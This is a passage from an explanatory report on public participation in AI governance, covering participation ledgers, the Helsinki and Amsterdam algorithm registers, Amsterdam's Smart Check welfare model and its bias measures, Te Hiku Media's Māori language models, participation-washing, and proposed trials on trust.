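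Giving developers 75% of the seats removed almost all the failures, but it would leave citizens with little power. It also would not help if the developers themselves acted in bad faith, for instance by ignoring what citizens proposed. Beltoft and colleagues accept that participation-washing is hard to prevent by design.

The simulation cannot show how real people would behave, because the researchers chose the probabilities themselves. They also labelled every proposal as harmful or harmless, but real participants would often disagree about which proposals are harmful. The simulated bad actors never coordinated, whereas an organised group would. The researchers did not train a model on the resulting document.

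The most practical finding is that the committee could not keep up with its workload. Citizens made 20 proposals a round, which alone filled the committee's limit of 20 items, and it also had to handle claims that a provision was contested. Even when every citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end.

### The participation ledger

A constitution can record what people disagreed about without showing whether the system changed. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a database that links each contribution to the changes it influenced and to tests of those changes. The chatbot complaint would produce these entries:

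| Entry | What it records | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | What someone provided, their role, their consent and any payment | The complaint, under a pseudonym, for use in tests only |
| Change | What staff altered, and in response to which contributions | The new requirement and the chatbot's revised instructions |
| Artifact | The exact version of a model, dataset or policy | The revised chatbot |
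| Test | The questions, the expected behaviour and the scoring method | The 60 questions about irreversible steps |
| Evaluation run | The result of a test on one version | 60 warnings out of 60 |

Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone later alters the entry, the new contents will produce a different code, so an auditor can detect the change.

Two further kinds of entry deal with enforcement and pay. Suppose a later version of the chatbot gives only 51 of the 60 warnings. A steward, such as a charity authorised to act for claimants, could issue a "capability voucher" that pauses the chatbot's answers about closing claims until it passes the test again. The people who wrote the test would earn a "participation credit" for catching the fault, and the office could convert that credit into money.

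The ledger cannot enforce a voucher by itself, so the office has to build the pause into its own release process or put it in the supplier's contract. Mushkani offers a model clause that makes it a breach of contract for a supplier not to deliver the ledger's records with each release.

Mushkani has not tested the ledger in a working public service. The evidence so far is a check that sample entries fit the format and a review of documents from four urban planning projects, at least three of which Mushkani had worked on. Only one project gave its payment terms, and none fully documented which contributions had led to which changes. This is evidence of the problem, at least in these projects, but not that the ledger would solve it.

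The ledger could also create new problems. Staff record the links, so they can leave out complaints they ignored. People might write poor tests to earn credits. A permanent record could expose claimants who fear an investigation, and it conflicts with their right to withdraw. Mushkani suggests pseudonyms, limits on credits, and storing sensitive material outside the ledger. The form-filling may still be too much for a small charity.

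### Public registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam

Cities have more experience with a simpler kind of record, the algorithm register, which is a public website that describes the algorithms a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). The City of Helsinki's page *Get to know AI Register* invites readers to take part in "building human-centred AI" by giving feedback. The City of Amsterdam (2021) described its register in almost the same words.

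At first, the registers contained little to comment on. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) counted five entries in Helsinki and three in Amsterdam, mostly for uncontroversial uses such as chatbots and parking control. Neither register covered welfare or law enforcement. Amsterdam had also removed two entries that year for unclear reasons. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) found four systems in Amsterdam's own register and 41 Amsterdam systems in the Dutch national register.

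Neither city appears to publish how much feedback its register receives. The best available evidence is a May 2023 survey described in openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*. Of the 99 residents who completed it, 94% had never heard of the register. After reading a short explanation, 39% said they would use it and 45% were unsure. Awareness across Amsterdam may have been even lower, since the respondents belonged to a survey panel and half of those invited did not finish.

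Of the respondents, 68% were at least somewhat interested in giving input on the city's algorithms, and 90% wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm. But one respondent pointed out that people would first need to know an algorithm was involved. A link to the register in every decision letter would probably reach more people than the website alone.

The national register also had a small audience. In a 2023 answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government reported about 400 visitors a week.

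People in Helsinki do send feedback about other things. The city's general feedback service receives about 60,000 messages a year, according to the City of Helsinki's *Statistics and utilization of feedback*. About 80% go to the division responsible for the urban environment, where the most common subjects are street maintenance, snow and badly parked vehicles. Residents can see an unploughed street, but they may never know that an algorithm has affected them. The average reply took 10.55 days in 2025. The city repairs individual problems such as a fallen traffic sign at once, while repeated messages on one subject can lead to broader changes.

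Registers may do more good inside government than outside it. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registering a system made Dutch civil servants consider its legal basis and risks. But watchdogs found the published information of limited use, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's register entry for a tool that helps caseworkers assess benefit claims. Eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices helped the researchers identify hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including claimants' inability to contest wrong decisions. The study included no claimants, but it did include intermediaries such as ombudsmen, who hear from people whose disputes with the city have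 gone unresolved.

A register could also show what feedback changed. Peljto and colleagues describe a proposed German national register that would date and keep every version of an entry. If the benefits office did the same and cited the complaints behind each revision, the 21 people who complained could check whether the new requirement was still in force.

### Fatigue, capture and unstable rules

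Participation often ends when a system launches, partly because continuing it is expensive. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a crisis-reporting project in Malawi where travel, translation and pay for community oversight cost more than a typical AI development budget. Short-term grants seldom cover such costs for as long as a system runs.

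Participants also tire, especially if nothing changes. One respondent to the Amsterdam survey said they had "wasted a lot of time" trying to give input through the city council. A team can ask less of people by reusing what they have already given. Once claimants have written the 60 questions, the office can run them on every new version of the chatbot without calling another meeting. Staff also need protection from too many requests. Eurocities' *How high-tech feedback is getting rid of bureaucracy* reports that thousands of residents demanding snowploughs overwhelmed Helsinki's customer service in the winter of 2018.

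As other people drop out, organised groups gain influence. Suppose 5% of claimants belong to a group whose members are ten times as likely as others to volunteer for the panel. An open call would give them about 34% of the places (50 ÷ 145), while random selection would give them about 5% if everyone chosen agreed to serve. Organised groups can still be acting in good faith. A disability charity, for example, may be the only body able to collect its members' complaints.

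Frequent revision causes other problems. Beltoft and colleagues warn that a constitution that is too fluid stops working as a constraint, while one that is too rigid comes to misrepresent the society it serves. Constant changes also prevent the office from learning whether any of them worked. Suppose the new warnings are meant to cut the share of users harmed from 10% to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the office needs about 1,350 survey replies from before the change and another 1,350 from after it. At 670 replies a month, that takes about two months on either side, so an office that rewrote its requirements every month couldn't collect enough replies between changes.

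The office can fix dangerous answers immediately but change its requirements only at scheduled reviews, perhaps twice a year. It also needs a safeguard against relaxing a requirement because the system fails it. If the chatbot gave only 51 of the 60 warnings, managers could propose that it warn users "in most cases", and the chatbot would pass without improving. To expose this, the office can run both the old and new tests at each review and publish both results. It can also require the Standards Panel's approval to weaken any requirement.

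## How much influence participants have had, and with what results

Organisations seldom record which contributions changed a system, so participants' overall influence cannot be measured directly. The evidence comes from collections of projects, a survey of developers and a few cases that outsiders have examined closely.

### Where participation happens

Mushkani recorded the stages at which people took part in each of the atlas's 131 projects. A project can appear at more than one stage.

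| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

About nine times as many projects involved people outside the development team in defining the problem as in developing the model. Building a model takes technical skill, which explains part of the gap. But the team also makes value judgements at that stage, such as which errors to penalise most. Participants in the Pittsburgh food-donation project set the algorithm's weights, so people without technical training can make such judgements.

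Community-led projects are the largest group in the atlas, with 39, followed by co-design with 26 and participatory governance with 22. Only six are public consultations. Because the atlas includes only projects with documented influence, it cannot show how common consultation or participation-washing is overall.

Mushkani warns against treating the atlas as a census. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects, partly because projects with English-language websites, disclosure duties or communications staff are easier to find. Unusual projects are also overrepresented among the 95 taken from Magana Arango and Shilton's review, because the two researchers sought variety and stopped searching when new projects no longer added a new region, theory or method.

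When Magana Arango and Shilton repeated their 2023 searches a year later, they also found that information about several countries' projects, including Colombia's AI policy website, had disappeared after changes of government. The atlas has an end date for only 29 projects, so it offers little evidence of how long participants' influence lasted.

### What companies do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with commercial practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, Amnesty International and government bodies, and identified five expected benefits of involving stakeholders. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one real system each person had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. From this, they estimated how much current practice contributes to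 each benefit.

| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it, out of 29 | Estimated contribution of company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing decision-making power | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
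| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, for a limited range of people |

Companies mostly involved people to make a better product. When asked why, 58% of respondents chose understanding stakeholders' needs and 48% chose making the system easier to use. Only 14% chose increasing public trust, and 11% chose giving agency to the people the system affects.

The groups they involved fit those reasons. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases, but people who did not use the system seldom did, even when it affected them. While 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public, so at least about six in seven of the respondents with such systems had not. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people.

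Kallina and colleagues found no significant evidence that respondents were more likely to involve a group they expected to affect. However, only about five respondents had involved the public, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Timing limited people's influence further. The most common methods, prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), take place after a company has decided what to build. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or the people it affects. Managers at the interviewee's company or a client's usually set them. Eight interviewees saw possible conflicts between commercial interests and what stakeholders might say. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management was concerned only about the company's reputation.

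The sample was mostly male and based in Britain, and the ratings in the table are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it, so companies in general may involve stakeholders less. Academic projects do not necessarily involve them more. Kallina and colleagues cite an analysis of 80 research articles in which most projects gave stakeholders no influence over a system's core objectives.

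### Smart Check: an objection without a veto

Claimants' representatives in Amsterdam challenged a core objective of Smart Check, the city's model for screening welfare applications. The model is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and records to journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Their *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals.

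Amsterdam began designing its welfare AI model in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications needed a closer look. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those they did investigate, and save €2.4 million a year.

In autumn 2021 city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, whose members included benefit recipients and their advocates. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that using an algorithm to look for fraudulent applications was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent. The council also objected to variables it considered discriminatory, such as year of birth.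 The developers removed variables that might discriminate, according to openresearch.amsterdam, but the city continued with the project.

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

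How biased a model looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for an applicant who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
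| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was harder on people without Dutch nationality, and the last suggests the opposite. City officials chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people without Dutch nationality were at about 30% greater risk. But an applicant whose papers were in order would care more about how likely applicants with papers in order were to be flagged, and on that measure the risk was 70% greater.

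The two comparisons differ because of how investigators had judged the applications. The figures imply that they considered 53% of Dutch nationals' applications to be in order, but only 40% of other people's. Because a smaller proportion of the second group's applications were considered in order, a high error rate among those applications affected a smaller share of the whole group. If the investigators' judgments were biased, the city's measure would have hidden part of the problem.

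The developers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had needed investigating and more weight to those in which someone with a Western nationality had. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of both groups. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Some trade-off between measures is unavoidable when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating.

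In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the revised model, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose and the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more persuasive because they published results for each group, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier data for them.

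In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants, by the city's rough estimate.

The Participation Council changed the model's variables, but 20 months passed between its letter and the decision to stop the project. The test results and the political risk of defending them seem to have influenced that decision more than the council's objection did. The advice of Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had monitored the project and, earlier that November, recommended ending it, may also have mattered more. The council's objection may have added to the political risk, but nobody can tell by how much.

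The council was right that the model might discriminate, but it took tests to show against whom. The tests also showed that caseworkers without the model were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. If the city had done what the council asked in March 2022, it would have spared people the pilot's wrongful investigations, but it might never have measured its staff's bias.

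Van der Vliet and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with different problems, such as benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. City councillors had little say either, since they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

### Te Hiku Media: control of the data

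Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, builds its own language technology, so it did not have to persuade a developer. For one of its projects in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, as Birhane and colleagues describe. The community did not share the recordings with companies, arguing that doing so would let businesses with no connection to the language shape the language's future.

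Te Hiku enforces this through its Kaitiakitanga, or stewardship, licences. Anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must first sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, mine Māori data, or build their own collections of Māori language (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, the licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations.

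Masakhane, an online community, brought together more than 400 people from over 20 countries to work on machine translation for African languages. Participants had a say at every stage, from collecting text to building models. But Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could still use the results to make products that bring speakers of those languages little benefit. The licence is meant to prevent this kind of use when data is shared openly.

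Te Hiku also decides when a model is good enough to release. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes one such decision about its speech recognition model. Engineers judge the model by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Te Hiku cut this rate from 27% to 10% over successive versions.

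One version of the model often lost text when a second person began to speak. The station's language specialists prepared an hour of radio news to test for the fault, and the engineers trained a new model that mostly corrected it and had a lower error rate. But the specialists noticed that the new model sometimes turned "whakamua" ("forward") into "haka mua", which is gibberish. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h" but still write "wh", and earlier models had handled this.

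An average can hide such a failure. Suppose that speakers of the regional dialect supply a tenth of the words in a test, and that the old model gets 12% of words wrong for both dialect speakers and everyone else. If the new model gets 16% wrong for dialect speakers and 7% for the others, the overall error rate falls to 7.9%. The engineers would see a large improvement even though the model had become worse for the station's own listeners.

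Te Hiku held the model back. It was willing to release a version that sometimes confused "ko" and "kua", since either could be grammatical, but not one that misrepresented the people it was for. The team suspected that the dialect problem came from 930 hours of added English recordings, in which an "h" sound usually corresponds to a written "h". It added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. These changes fixed the problem and further reduced the error rate.

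The specialists' authority mattered as much as their knowledge. Outside advisers could have reported the fault, but a manager with a launch date to meet could have released the model anyway.

The evidence is limited because Te Hiku's staff wrote the paper and had no comparison with a model built by outsiders. Most of the gain in accuracy may have come from a better model design and from training data that grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Two or three specialists made judgments on behalf of five tribes, whose members might sometimes disagree with them. The licence binds only people who sign it, and Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty. The licence may therefore do little to stop a company from training a model on Māori speech found elsewhere.

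Benefit claimants in Amsterdam could not easily copy Te Hiku's approach. The city already held their records, and new applicants who withheld information would probably have had to give up their claims.

### Participation-washing

When participants have no authority, an organisation can take credit for consulting them without giving anything up. Bondre's essay, which draws on *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* by Sloane and colleagues, describes several ways this happens. Some organisations ask for views only after they have settled the problem and the technical approach. Others present poorly paid work, such as labelling data, as community engagement. An organisation may also hear mainly from educated people who are easy to reach, then claim to speak for everyone.

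Birhane and colleagues compare the danger to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs. This made colonial orders appear to have local consent and so strengthened the colonial government. The researchers also argue that consultations run by private organisations cannot replace democratic decisions on matters of major public concern, such as the coercive enforcement of law.

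Better-run workshops would not fully answer this criticism, because participants cannot realistically conclude that nobody should build a system if the project's funding depends on delivering one. Bondre gives the example of Danish job centres, where data scientists assumed they would build an algorithm to profile individuals. Caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation, which profiling jobseekers could not fix.

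However, people with little power can still find faults. The Participation Council got year of birth removed from Smart Check, which helped applicants whose age had counted against them, whether or not the council had a veto. Members of the public who helped write a constitution for an Anthropic model raised accessibility, which the company's staff had missed, and the resulting model showed less social bias. Parents in the child-welfare workshops identified harms that the developers had overlooked, and Snohomish County's assembly asked for a way to appeal against algorithmic decisions, though nobody had to act on the parents' findings or the assembly's request.

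A critic could reply that small corrections make a bad project easier to defend, and Amsterdam provides some support for this. The account on openresearch.amsterdam concludes that participation played "a crucial role" in developing Smart Check, although it also reports that the participants had asked the city to stop. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register does not mention that request. It lists the city's impact assessments and states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

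To keep the benefit of limited consultation without misleading anyone, an organisation has to publish what participants asked for, including any request to stop, and what it did in response. Amsterdam could have written that it removed the variables the council objected to but went ahead against the council's advice. Residents might still have thought the decision wrong, but they would have known who was responsible for it.

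### Trust, trustworthiness or both

Participation could make people trust a system more, make the system more trustworthy, or both. Magana Arango and Shilton examined the tasks that participants shared with developers in the 95 projects they studied, and described how each task might contribute to trust and to trustworthiness. The table shows some of their entries.

| Shared task | What participants learn, which could affect their trust | What developers can do, which could make the system more trustworthy |
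|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Why the developers chose to automate it | Choose a problem that suits the setting |
| Collecting and labelling data | What the data include and leave out | Spot bias and unacceptable uses of data |
| Training the model | What the model optimises | Tune the model to the setting |
| Auditing | How often the system fails, and in what ways | Learn which outputs people find unacceptable |
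| Deciding whether to adopt the system | Its risks, its performance and how it would change the organisation | No entry |

These effects are plausible but have not been measured. Magana Arango and Shilton found very little research on how participation affects trust or trustworthiness in practice. Only 57 of the 95 projects described their methods in enough detail to match them to stages of development. Magana Arango and Shilton looked at what participants did and inferred what participants and developers could have learned. Testing those links would require measuring trust and the system's quality with and without participation.

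The table's empty cell is questionable, because participation may contribute most to trustworthiness at that stage. Declining to adopt a system can protect people better than any improvement to it, and an organisation that lets affected people refuse a system gives them a reason to trust it.

Taking part does not always increase trust, and it can reduce it. Van der Vliet said of Smart Check, "We distrusted it from the start", and meetings with the developers did not change her mind. The pilot's results suggest that her distrust was justified. In the food-donation project, participants generally reported more trust, but one volunteer lost some after learning the staff's priorities. If developers counted only increases in trust as success, they would count both cases as failures.

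The evidence that participation can improve a system is somewhat stronger, because the changes are visible. Te Hiku's specialists found a fault that did not show in the error rate, and Amsterdam's council got variables removed. But neither case shows that the improvement required participation. A university linguist might have noticed the missing dialect, and a lawyer might have objected to the use of age.

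Claims about public trust often rest on anecdotes. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) describes how Evanston, Illinois, invited residents to examine health data and add local knowledge before publishing them. The data showed that life expectancy in a mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. Gordon reports that residents were generally willing to work with the city and did not treat the figures with suspicion. This is encouraging, but Gordon gives no measurements of trust, and the residents were not discussing an AI system.

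Birhane and colleagues caution that some benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment or new connections, appear gradually and are hard to measure. A cost-benefit analysis could therefore make a worthwhile project look wasteful. Researchers can reduce this problem by following participants for longer and asking them what they gained, but still need some evidence that the benefits occurred.

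### What people who did not take part would think

Most people affected by a system will never attend a workshop about it, and they depend on what the organisation tells them. This is why Magana Arango and Shilton call participation an expensive way to build trust.

An announcement can raise trust even when nothing has improved, as the fictitious update did in the image-recognition experiment. News that the public helped design a system might have a similar effect. In Google DeepMind's AI policy study, people who took part in discussions were more satisfied than people who only gave their views to an AI system. Neither study shows how people who were not involved would react to such news.

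Researchers could find out with true statements about Smart Check. They would show each resident one of three descriptions, chosen at random:

- **Testing only:** The city tested the model for bias before piloting it.
- **Testing and advice:** The city also consulted a council representing claimants, and removed variables to which the council objected.
- **Testing, advice and objection:** The council also asked the city to stop the project, but the city continued.

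If residents who read about the advice trusted the model more than those who read only about the testing, the news of participation would have raised trust. If that gain vanished among residents who also read about the objection, a city could win trust by leaving the objection out. The difference in trust between the two groups that read about the advice would roughly measure how much trust a city can gain by participation-washing.

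Such an experiment needs enough people to detect a modest effect. Suppose answers on a seven-point trust scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A difference of 0.3 points is then 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people

or nearly 1,200 for all three groups. An effect half as large would require four times as many.

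### What a convincing trial would compare

An experiment that uses only descriptions of systems cannot show whether participation makes the systems better. To test that, researchers need to compare several systems. For example, if 20 benefits offices each planned to build a similar model for checking claims, researchers could randomly choose ten to develop it with claimants and give the other ten the same money and time for expert testing. If the second group didn't get equal resources, any improvement in the first might come from the extra work rather than from the claimants.

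Testers who don't know which offices involved claimants would then measure how often each model wrongly flags people in different groups. Researchers and claimants would have to agree on the measures beforehand, since Smart Check looked biased against different groups depending on which measure the journalists used. Surveys would measure claimants' trust a few months after launch and again a year later.

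The trial could separate three effects that individual cases mix together.

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Participation on the system | Error rates in offices that involved claimants and offices that did not |
| Taking part on a person's trust | Volunteers whom the office picked by lot to take part, and volunteers it did not pick |
| News of participation on other claimants' trust | Claimants in the same office who did and did not receive an accurate account of it |

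Picking participants by lot matters because people who volunteer may trust the office more, or have more complaints, than people who do not. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would confuse those differences with the effect of taking part.

A trial with 20 offices would still be small for the first comparison, however many claimants answered the surveys, because each office has only one model. With ten offices on each side, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in error rates only if that difference were about 1.3 times the standard deviation between offices. It could miss a smaller but still valuable benefit.

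The researchers should also check whether claimants' trust matches the models' error rates. If claimants who heard about participation trusted their office's model more, even where it made as many mistakes as the others, hearing about participation would have raised their trust without the model being any more trustworthy. In that case, the office should publish the error rates with its account of who took part.
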